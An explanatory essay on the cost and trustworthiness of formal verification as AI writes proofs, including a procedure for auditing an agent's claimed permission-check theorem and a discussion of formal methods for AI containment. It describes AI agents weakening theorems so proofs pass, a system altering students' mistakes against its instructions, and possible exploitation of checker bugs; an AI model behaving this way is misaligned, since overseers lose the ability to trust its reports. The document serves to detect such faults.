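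The proof is usually the longest part. The seL4 team wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand in about 11 person-years, a rate of about 15,000 lines per person-year, or nearly 70 per working day.

Checking takes anywhere from under a minute of computer time for CapybaraKV to almost two hours for remix7531's proofs about libsecp256k1. Slow checks delay the people or AI systems writing the proof, because they have to run the checker after every attempt. Many tools use a verification-condition generator, which turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers conceded that this method has not yet scaled inside proof assistants, in either Rocq or Lean. For example, if checking each step of the code takes time proportional to the number of facts already collected, a function ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to check.

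Finally, proofs need maintenance when the code changes. The seL4 team's 2009 paper describes how the developers, after finishing a large part of the proof, added single-use tokens that let a program reply to a message. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about how the kernel creates and deletes tokens. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. A company could run into the same problem if it adds single-use approvals to a permission check built for permanent ones.

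### Proof-to-code ratios

People often compare verification projects by lines of proof per line of code. The first four rows below come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on microkerneldude, the blog of seL4 co-creator Gernot Heiser. CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale, and Ironclad is a verified software stack from Microsoft Research.

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
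|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 11 person-years |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6 | 2 person-years |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 5 | |
| CapybaraKV | Verus | 5,531 | counted with proof | 14,255 | 2.6 | 1.5 years, by a team |
| SHA-256 | Rocq | 235 | 416 | 6,539 | 28 | |
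| Scalar multiplication | Rocq | 300 | | 6,400 | 21 | |

CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The more familiar figure for seL4, 23 times, is based on all 200,000 lines of proof, including some that a program generated.

microkerneldude calls the ratio meaningless and uses a sorting function to explain why. Suppose the specification requires only that the result be in order and have the same length as the input. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Adding the condition that every number in the result must also occur in the input rules that function out, but still lets it sort 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification also has to require that each number occur equally often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases, but the proof gets longer each time.

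A low ratio can therefore mean a good tool or a weak theorem. It is still useful for a rough estimate when two projects prove similar properties of similar code.

### An estimate for a 2,000-line permission service

At the rate of seL4's usual figures (200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C), the invoice company's service would need about 46,000 lines of proof and 4.6 person-years. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers:

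| Assumption | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's usual figures, in proportion to code | 46,000 | 4.6 |
| seL4's handwritten proof, without reusable tools | 39,000 | 2.6 |
| SeKVM's figures, in proportion to code | 13,000 | 1.1 |
| seL4's handwritten proof, in proportion to the square of the size | 9,000 | 0.6 |

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, conventional certification at a high security level costs $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb, or $2 million for this service, and provides less assurance than a proof. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016) estimated that verified software cost two to three times as much as ordinary software.

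The last row of the table relies on a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. microkerneldude finds this intuitive, because code that preserves an invariant can be affected by a lot of state, and a lot of other code can change that state. For example, if a service has 20 operations and 10 invariants about its shared state, proving that each operation preserves each invariant takes 200 proofs, and doubling both numbers raises the total to 800.

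The square rule probably underestimates the proof effort for small programs. One small system in the same comparison has 500 lines of code and 5,000 lines of proof, far more proof than the rule would predict from the larger systems, possibly because every project requires some work regardless of its size. Under the rule, doubling the size of the service would quadruple the effort of proving it.

Splitting a program into parts helps for the same reason. If verifying a whole program takes effort V, and the program consists of k equal and independent parts, verifying each part separately takes V/k² and verifying all of them takes V/k. Four parts would take a quarter of the effort. Real parts also need specifications for the connections between them, so the reduction is smaller. LeanGuard makes such a split by separating the decision from the code that collects the facts. seL4 is hard to split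 because almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else.

Concurrency can undo the saving in proof effort. If two tool calls each take ten steps, the steps can run in 184,756 orders, and with three such calls the number is about 5.6 trillion. Concurrent separation logic avoids checking each order separately, but somebody has to find an invariant of the shared state that all threads preserve.

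Suppose the agent may send at most L emails, and n is the number already sent. A service that handles one call at a time needs only the invariant n ≤ L. If the service releases its lock while it waits for the mail server, another call can start before n goes up. The service then also has to count the emails in progress, k, and the invariant becomes n + k ≤ L. All code that starts, finishes or cancels an email has to update k correctly, including the code that handles a lost connection. Changing a few lines can therefore require new proofs for all of that code.

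### How AI has changed proof writing

AI has saved the most effort in writing proof text. Zoe Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code, a coding agent, prove the correctness of one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs. The agent wrote all of the proof, about 6,000 lines, in 94.5 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a 4,200-line proof for a closely related stage.

That is about 63 lines per hour, nearly as many as a member of the seL4 team wrote in a day. Line counts overstate the agent's productivity if it needs more lines to prove the same thing, and the two CertiRocq proofs are about different transformations. The agent also had the human proof as a template, and an expert guided it throughout.

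Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the same division of labour. Claude completed many difficult proof steps alone, but an expert still had to act as project manager. In later projects, people managed much more work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, the landmark 2005 Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

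The agents produced about six billion tokens, or about 460 per line of the finished proof. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the dependencies between theorems. An agent can pick a theorem from the graph and prove it without knowing how the others are proved, much as the proof of a C function relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls.

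The only human mathematical input was occasionally telling the agents what to prove next. But nobody had to decide what the final theorem should state, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and was already in Lean's mathematical library. A tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project on ordinary software is the one by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem, whose OSS-Verify theorems appeared earlier. It began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed many generated inputs to a library and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source projects. A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, and only the range of inputs has to change:

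- The test runs the program on the inputs that the fuzzer happens to generate.
- The theorem covers every input b under 64 MB: run(test, b) exits normally.

Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post about it, so this calendar time doesn't measure how much work people did.

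The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) both put the total at about 180 million lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion, which doesn't fit the other accounts.

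Failed proofs exposed real errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the theorems therefore cover repaired code and don't protect a company that still runs the old versions.

Besides the limits already mentioned (a single thread, and only the library calls that each test makes), the guarantee has others:

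- Each program has a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in.
- The proof relies on a model of how Linux and the processor behave.
- Most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C library loaded at run time.

Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, specifications for those it could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. The 239 proofs are therefore the successes from a larger set of attempts. Outsiders can try to prove the remaining programs themselves, which should show more clearly how difficult they are.

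The project also proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format. According to OpenNET, Claude showed that the code follows the published standard.

### The work left to people in other projects

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to do similar work for the processors in most servers. Two security companies, Zellic and V12, began in mid-September 2026 and had their first results by the end of October. One of their Lean theorems covers a complete run of a Linux program, including memory allocation, input and output.

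Their difficulties show how much the platform matters. Before a C program's own code starts, the standard library sets up the process. On x86, glibc's setup uses about ten times as many distinct instructions as that of the simpler library in the RISC-V project. One step calls a function that compares two strings. The RISC-V version of this function has 14 instructions, while the version glibc selects for the team's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

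The theorem also assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that Linux grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. It allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden first. For a permission check, that would be acceptable only if the agent runtime denies the action when the check crashes.

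Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance. Much of the experts' work should be reusable, because a processor model and a vocabulary for writing theorems can be used for many programs, though each program still needs its own theorem statement.

Theorem's own project needed less human work. Its *lf-lean* reports on translating all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean and proving the translations correct. AI models translated 97% without help. People solved six very hard statements in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 3 person-months for the translation and 2.5 person-years for the proofs. That comparison leaves out the work of building the system that generated the tasks.

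Microsoft is reducing the proof work by rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, so the proofs don't need separation logic. People still have to turn each cryptographic standard into a formal specification and check that the two match.

| Project | Source of the specification | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | existing fuzz tests | trusted models, project direction |
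| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean's mathematical library | choosing what to prove next, building the platform |
| lf-lean | the original textbook | six hard statements, building the system |
| CertiRocq | meaning of the compiler's languages | guidance, an earlier proof as template |
| x86 programs | statements written for each program | processor model, expert guidance |
| SymCrypt | published standards | formal versions of the standards |

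### What a test can't specify

"Does not crash" has the same meaning for nearly every program, so a tool can generate this specification for thousands of libraries. The invoice company also wants a proof that its permission check works, and the main theorem would be:

for every call c: the check allows c ⇒ the user authorised c.

Existing tests don't define "authorised". The company might have 200 examples of calls that the check should allow or refuse, but a program could pass all of them and be wrong about the next call. A no-crash theorem doesn't supply the definition either, because it would be true even of a check that always returns "allow" or always returns "deny".

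Automation helps less with permission policies than with no-crash theorems. An AI system can prove a thousand libraries won't crash without asking anyone what they are for, but to write permission policies for a thousand companies, it has to find out what each company wants. AI can draft the policies, but somebody has to decide whether each draft is right.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in these things, but their example is a good one. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model describe the code of an agent toolkit in Lean, and sometimes in the modelling language TLA+. He got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and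 Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the Lean or TLA+ model might not match the code and the properties might not be the ones that matter.

Some parts of a permission service do have ready-made specifications. If the company rewrites the service to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification of the new one. The published standard for the format of tool calls can serve as the specification of the code that reads them. A short, slow version of the decision procedure can define what a complicated, fast one must return. The company still has to check the first version against what it wants, but only once per rule, however often programmers rewrite the code.

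### What still resists automation

AI might find invariants for shared state as well as it finds other proof steps, but neither the RISC-V nor the x86 project tested this, because both cover only single-threaded programs. Cherny's race conditions are evidence that AI can find bugs in concurrent code, but proving that none are left is harder.

Models of hardware and operating systems take a different kind of work, because a proof checker can't verify that a model matches a real processor. People have to compare the two and run tests. That effort is worthwhile for a processor that millions of people use, which is why Leip describes the execution model and the checker as one-time work. But a sandbox may also depend on a particular network card or version of Linux, and each of these needs its own model or becomes an unproved assumption.

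Code that changes quickly needs proofs that someone can repair quickly. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) treats proof repair as one of the main topics for anyone designing such a language. Proofs about compiled programs are especially sensitive to change, because a new compiler version can alter the machine code even if nobody has edited the source. The old theorem is then about machine code that the company no longer runs.

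This may not matter much if an AI system can write a new proof overnight, but the specification changes too. Andrews and Zhang's agents have copied 4,071 functions of CPython 3.15.2 into Lean, with a second agent reviewing every copy. When the next version of Python changes one of these functions, someone has to determine whether the new behaviour is intended before an agent can usefully update the theorem.

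Proofs of this size are also far too long for people to read. Reading 180 million lines at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 25 working years. In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because other people read, discuss and reuse it, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the case against verification now that engineers have become enthusiastic about it.

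Machine checking removes most of this objection, since a kernel checks a long proof as reliably as a short one and people only have to read the theorem and its definitions. But a reader is unlikely to notice if an AI system has exploited a bug in the kernel, like the two that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. Also, if the code changes, no person can repair a 600,000-line proof by hand, so the company needs a sufficiently capable AI system for as long as it uses the code.

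Even checking such proofs can be slow. One machine would take about ten months to check 180 million lines at the speed of remix7531's Rocq proofs, or about two weeks at the speed of Amazon's Isabelle proofs. The range is wide because lines of proof differ so much. The 239 proofs are about separate programs, so many machines can share the work.

### Forecasts and doubts

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that proofs suit language models unusually well, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He also expected AI to increase demand for proofs, since he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The projects of 2026 support his view that proofs suit language models. His claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker was too strong,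 given the bugs in Lean's kernel.

Keles wrote in November 2026 that AI had made verification mainstream. He is very optimistic about it, but hearing that someone has "formally verified" a system still doesn't give him much confidence, because people mean such different things by the phrase. A company could use it for a proof that its system doesn't crash or for a proof of its whole permission policy.

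A proof can rule out only the bugs that its specification excludes, and earlier examples in cryptography include bugs in specifications. The most enthusiastic forecasts should therefore be read with caution. TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a podcast episode, anticipates cryptographic systems with no bugs at all. It describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, which writes proofs about compiled code, as a turning point.

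Some older doubts also look weaker now. In April 2025, microkerneldude gave automatic solvers practically no chance of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. Those solvers search for a proof on their own, whereas AI agents write proofs step by step in tools like Rocq and Lean, as people do. The agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 80 times as long as the handwritten proof of seL4, so length alone is evidently no longer the barrier. A kernel is still harder in other ways, because its specification takes 4,900 lines rather than the theorem's one, and it has to work with real hardware.

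Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends a cautious investment in verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines, with definite plans to get the verified versions adopted. For larger programs, it suggests adding other security measures that can deliver results sooner. Sandbox runtimes, log writers and the engines that evaluate permission rules can fit the recommendation for smaller programs, because thousands of companies could share the cost of one proof. The invoice company's own rules about suppliers and contracts don't qualify, because no other company uses them.

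## Checking the specification and auditing a claim of verification

The invoice company has to write the specification of its own rules, perhaps with an AI system's help, and no proof checker can determine whether that specification matches what the company wants. Projects that translate mathematics into Lean have the same problem. *AIProver* (2026) describes a typical division of labour, in which Lean checks that a statement is well formed and that its proof contains no placeholders such as `sorry`, while a separate judge decides whether the statement means the same as the original text.

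### True theorems about the wrong thing

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. Kimina turned the false claim into a provable statement about every natural number x. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9, and an implication whose hypothesis is never true holds whatever its conclusion. When the claim used 45 instead, Kimina made x a real number, as it should have.

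Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a translator turns a wrong input into a true theorem. The opposite mistake, error induction, turns a correct input into a false statement. If someone already knows whether the input was right, they can detect both mistakes by using a proof assistant to try to prove the statement and its negation. This test can't detect a translator that ignores the content of the input, such as one that turns every correct claim into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1.

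Small changes in wording can also empty a theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum:

- The first is right. Some point x in the set has a value at least as large as the value at every other point.
- The second forgets to require that the set contain any points, so it is false.
- The third swaps two quantifiers. For every point y, there is some point x with a value at least as large. This is true of any function at all, because x can be y itself.

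The second version does little harm because nobody can prove it. The third is more dangerous because its proof succeeds. A theorem about a permission check could have the same fault if it only required that, for every call the check allows, some policy permits that call. One can make up such a policy for any call, so the theorem has to name the company's own policy.

Definitions in a library can differ from what a reader expects. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to translate into Lean the textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks almost identical, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain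 the identity matrix, so the translated statement is false. One of three human reviewers gave the translation full marks.

Subtraction of natural numbers is a similar trap for permission checks. In Lean, 5 − 6 is 0 if both are natural numbers. Suppose an agent may send five emails, and the specification requires that limit − sent is never negative. If limit and sent are natural numbers, this requirement holds even after the agent has sent a thousand emails.

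A specification can also leave out a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification requires the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, it permits the answer [9]. In an example from the benchmark *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote the precondition "True", which permits every input, although the task stated several restrictions.

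All of these theorems are at least about the right program. If an AI system first describes the code in a modelling language, that description may be wrong too. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well language models write such descriptions in TLA+. According to Tolmach and Klaus, its developers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

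In another case, a model described how the machines in a ZooKeeper cluster elect a leader. The description kept the votes in a set, but the real code uses a map, in which a machine's new vote replaces its old one. If a machine votes for A and then changes to B, the set contains both votes. A theorem may therefore be true of the description but false of the real program, or vice versa.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

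Zhang and colleagues measured how often translations into Lean were faithful, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. For two newer models, only one of the judges was available. SysMoBench instead compares TLA+ descriptions with recordings of the real system.

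| What the AI wrote | Accepted by the tool | Also passed a check of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean statements, GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Lean statements, GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Lean statements, Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| TLA+ descriptions of real systems | nearly 100% | about 46% |

(Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5% for the first row, from an earlier version of the paper.) People reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors.

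Much of this gap came from Lean's error messages. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that Lean accepted, of which 45 were faithful. With the error messages, it produced 203 that Lean accepted, of which 127 were faithful. The messages almost tripled the number of faithful translations, but the number of unfaithful ones that Lean accepted rose from 9 to 76. Translations that took more steps were less often faithful. When the agent finished in one or two steps, 82.9% were faithful, compared with 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24, though harder statements probably also take more steps.

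*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, shows how such repairs go wrong. Experts found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, and Lean rejected the translation because the dimensions didn't match. The system then fixed the student's mistake so that Lean would accept the translation, even though its instructions were to preserve mistakes.

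Silent correction is a concern for a company that wants to find errors in a draft policy. Cornish and colleagues found it in all four specialised translators they tested, and those that were best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models did it much less.

The newest models translate most textbook mathematics correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected, and classified only 4 as real errors. In most of the others, the judge was wrong or the textbook statement was flawed. These results may be too favorable, because Claude Opus 5.5 helped to review its own translations, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted.

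Better translators also make a judge's warnings less informative. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good specifications and misses 10% of bad ones. If 30% of specifications are bad, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%. A company with a very good translator will see mostly false alarms, and its staff may start to ignore them.

Programs are harder to specify than textbook statements because their behaviour is messier. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) explains how SysMoBench tests a description of one of its eleven systems. The benchmark cuts a recording of the real system into short pieces, each containing an action and the states before and after it. The description passes if it leads from the first state to the second. Descriptions averaged 46% on this test and passed only 41% of checks on expert-written properties,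 such as that two threads never hold the same lock at once.

Wang and colleagues studied 13,716 AI-written Rust files with specifications and proofs for Verus. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. Tests with concrete inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. For 63.2% of the files that passed these tests, Verus could prove the specification equivalent to a reference specification.

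These numbers overstate how many specifications are wrong, since a failed proof of equivalence doesn't establish a difference. The reference can also be wrong. In 84.1% of the accepted files that the comparison flagged, Verus failed to prove that the new specification was no stricter than the reference, which may mean that the reference left something out. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of those 36, 10 of the 11 files that had failed the comparison with it turned out to be equivalent.

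People also write specifications that don't match the problems they describe. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports this mismatch in 8.5% of a benchmark's human-written specifications, compared with 2.6% of the AI-written ones that had gone through the checks in the paper's system.

### A procedure for checking a specification

Suppose an AI agent reports that it has proved the following theorem about the company's check on emails, where c is a call and F is the data about suppliers and files:

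valid(F) ∧ check(c, F) = allow ⇒ recipient(c) ∈ suppliers(F)

The condition valid(F) was supposed to rule out corrupted data. It requires, in part, that the file store contain the company's contracts. The agent couldn't finish a proof step about attachments, so it added a requirement that every file in the store be an invoice. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. The company can find this fault and several others in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

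1. List everything the theorem takes on trust. Rocq's command `Print Assumptions` and Lean's `#print axioms` list the axioms and unfinished proofs behind a theorem, including those in libraries. A text search of the agent's own files would have missed the gap in the AI-written SHA-256 proofs. The company should also compare the code and the theorem with the versions it approved. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) includes such a comparison, to see whether models had changed the code or the conditions that they were supposed to work with.

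2. Show that the hypotheses can hold. Somebody writes down one realistic F, with two suppliers, one invoice and one contract, and tries to prove valid(F). The attempt fails because the contract isn't an invoice. No F satisfies both conditions, so the theorem would be true even of a check that allows everything. Wang and colleagues automate the reverse test by asking Verus to prove that a precondition is always false or a postcondition always true. If Verus succeeds, the specification is empty. If it fails, the question stays open.

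3. Plant bugs. With the bad condition gone, someone deletes the code that stops the agent from attaching contracts and asks for a new proof. The proof still succeeds, since the theorem mentions only recipients, so the specification lacks a rule. It also succeeds for a check that denies every call. The theorem therefore needs an "if and only if".

4. Write the specification twice. A second person works from the company's written policy without seeing the first version, and a prover then tries to derive each version from the other. Suppose the first version requires the main recipient to be a supplier, and the second requires this of everyone in copy too. The first follows from the second. The attempt to derive the second from the first fails, and an email that copies in a stranger shows why. Somebody at the company now has to decide which version is right. LeanGuard's independent definition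 of its temporal rules serves the same purpose.

5. Run the specification as a program. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses a tool that translates Verus specifications into executable code for this purpose. The company can feed random calls and real calls from its log to both the specification and the permission check, then look at every difference. If the proof is about a Lean or TLA+ description of the code, the same test shows where the description and the code disagree. In the study of human-written and AI-written specifications, random tests caught two errors that a language-model judge had missed, which reduced the number of wrong specifications from 7 to 5 out of 188.

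6. Ask someone who didn't write the proof to review the theorem. The reviewer reads the statement and every definition it uses, and can skip the proof. A good exercise is to predict the verdict on twenty difficult calls before running the specification on them. One reviewer isn't enough. On the rejected translations that Zhang and colleagues used to test their review method, pairs of human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus report that language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications in Verus-SpecGym.

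After these steps, the theorem might look like this:

check(c, F) = allow ⇔ every recipient of c is in suppliers(F), and every attachment of c has a recorded type other than "contract"

Step 5 needs particular care if a language model translated the code, because the model may make a different mistake each time. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator based on a formal definition of the programming language. Programmers can correct a faulty rule in such a translator once, which fixes the mistake for every program that uses the rule.

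### An audit of the invoice agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what matters when part of the evidence is a formal proof: whether the proof is sound, the tools are trustworthy, the verified model matches the real system, people can trace every assumption, and the theorems cover the critical properties. The last three are the hard ones for the invoice company to establish.

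Suppose the company has done unusually well. It has a hypervisor with a complete isolation proof, which is more than Amazon has for Nitro today. It runs the agent's shell in one virtual machine, and the permission check, the log writer and the mail tool in another. The check has a proof of the theorem above, and the log uses the verified HMAC. A witness on a third machine keeps the newest tag and the number of entries. The company now claims that every email the agent causes to leave the company:

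- (a) obeys the company's policy, and
- (b) has an entry in the log that nobody can change or remove unnoticed.

The claim depends on at least eleven links:

| Link | What has to be true | Status | If only this link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | the two machines can't read or change each other's data | proved | |
| Permission check | it allows exactly what the specification permits | proved | |
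| HMAC routine | it computes the right tags | proved, but the strength of SHA-256 is assumed | |
| Specification | it matches the company's policy | tested | (a) is false |
| Adapter | its facts match the real suppliers and files | tested | (a) is false |
| Agent runtime | it logs each call, then runs exactly what the check allowed | tested | both can be false |
| Shell tool | it starts every command in the shell's own machine | tested | both can be false |
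| Witness | it keeps the right tag and count | tested | (b) can be false |
| Key storage | only the log writer and the auditor have the key | assumed | false new entries are possible |
| Configuration | the shell's machine has no network connection | assumed | both can be false |
| User's approval | the person understood and meant to approve this email | assumed | (a) can be false |

Some of these failures are worse than others. If somebody files a contract under "invoice", the adapter passes on the wrong type and the agent can mail the contract to a supplier. This breaks the policy, but the email is in the log and an auditor can find it. With the witness in place, someone who steals the key can only add false entries.

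Approval is a weaker safeguard because a busy person may approve an email without reading the attachment, even if the software ties the approval to that exact email, as LeanGuard does. If the policy lets staff approve new addresses, an attacker may only need an address that looks right.

Three unproved links can defeat both parts of the claim. The runtime and the shell tool do so only if they contain a bug, which tests may find. The configuration needs no bug. Suppose a technician connects the shell's machine to the office network for an afternoon to install a spreadsheet library, and then forgets to disconnect it. The office mail server accepts messages from any computer on that network. A script in the shell can now mail a contract to a stranger, and all three theorems remain true:

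- The hypervisor kept the two machines apart. The contract left through a connection that someone had permitted.
- The permission check made no mistake, since no call reached it.
- Every HMAC tag is correct, but the log has no entry for this email.

The company can make this link stronger without a new theorem. A short program could stop the agent from starting whenever the shell's machine has a network device. A daily test could check whether the mail server can be reached from inside the shell. If the mail server also required a password that only the mail tool has, an open connection alone would not let the script send email through it. The script could still use an open connection to upload the contract to a website. The company's claim covers only email, so it might remain true even if the contract became public, another case of a specification that doesn't serve its purpose.

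As an invented example, if each of the eleven links had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%. If the three proofs meant that three of the links could never fail, the chance would be 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. Real links are not equally weak, and an attacker looks for the weakest, so a proof is most useful for a link that the company would otherwise expect to fail. For many companies, that is more likely to be the network settings than the HMAC code.

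### The dispute over formal methods for AI safety

The audit concerns one company's emails, but some researchers have hoped for much more from proofs. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a formal model of the world, a formal specification of safety and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares this with how structural engineers model the forces on a bridge, and argues that the proposal goes far beyond such methods by promising strong guarantees about safety itself.

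Dickson's main objection is that nobody can specify the harms that matter. A proof that an AI system will never design a dangerous DNA sequence would need a formal account of what each sequence does in a human body, and biologists are nowhere near having one. The invoice company has a smaller version of the same problem with deceptive emails.

Critics of the post called the DNA example a straw man, because supporters of provable safety had proposed narrower questions. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the criticised proposals with Max Tegmark, also pointed to the rapid progress of AI theorem provers and cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast was right, as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but better provers don't solve the problem of defining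 harm. Another commenter thought that narrow properties of C code could be proved but that the ambitious proposals were unrealistic, and the projects of the two years since then fit that view.

Digital containment is one of the narrower questions. Whether data can pass from one virtual machine to another is a question about bits, and it has an exact answer in terms of noninterference. Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) have shifted their focus toward containment. The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" is now called *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), and its writer describes the goal as keeping AI in a box. Gekker and colleagues similarly suggest proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on the data it can send out hold. They expect such proofs to secure many vulnerable components but not to remove all risks.

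*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* takes a similar middle position. It argues that proofs connect a program to its specification but not the specification to the world. It still recounts that a researcher in AI control, who works on using untrustworthy AI systems safely, asked for help making sure that SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, isn't broken. The researcher's plans relied heavily on SSH. A proof about it would remove one way for those plans to fail, though it wouldn't make any model trustworthy.

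Containment is easier to specify when a system does less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for data centres that run AI models. The design includes as few features as possible and applies formal methods to the most critical components. It also requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND says operators could build such centres with existing technology, but these restrictions limit their general use, so it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An agent that emails suppliers and installs packages would be much less useful there.

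The software that runs a language model also has an unusually clear specification. The next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. Fast implementations take shortcuts, such as reusing work from earlier requests and processing many users' requests together. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by the British research agency ARIA. Keystone aims to prove that the fast version still computes the same function. The proof would rule out bugs that mix up two users' requests, for example. It wouldn't cover the quality of the output, so a deceptive email would count as correct if the weights produce one.

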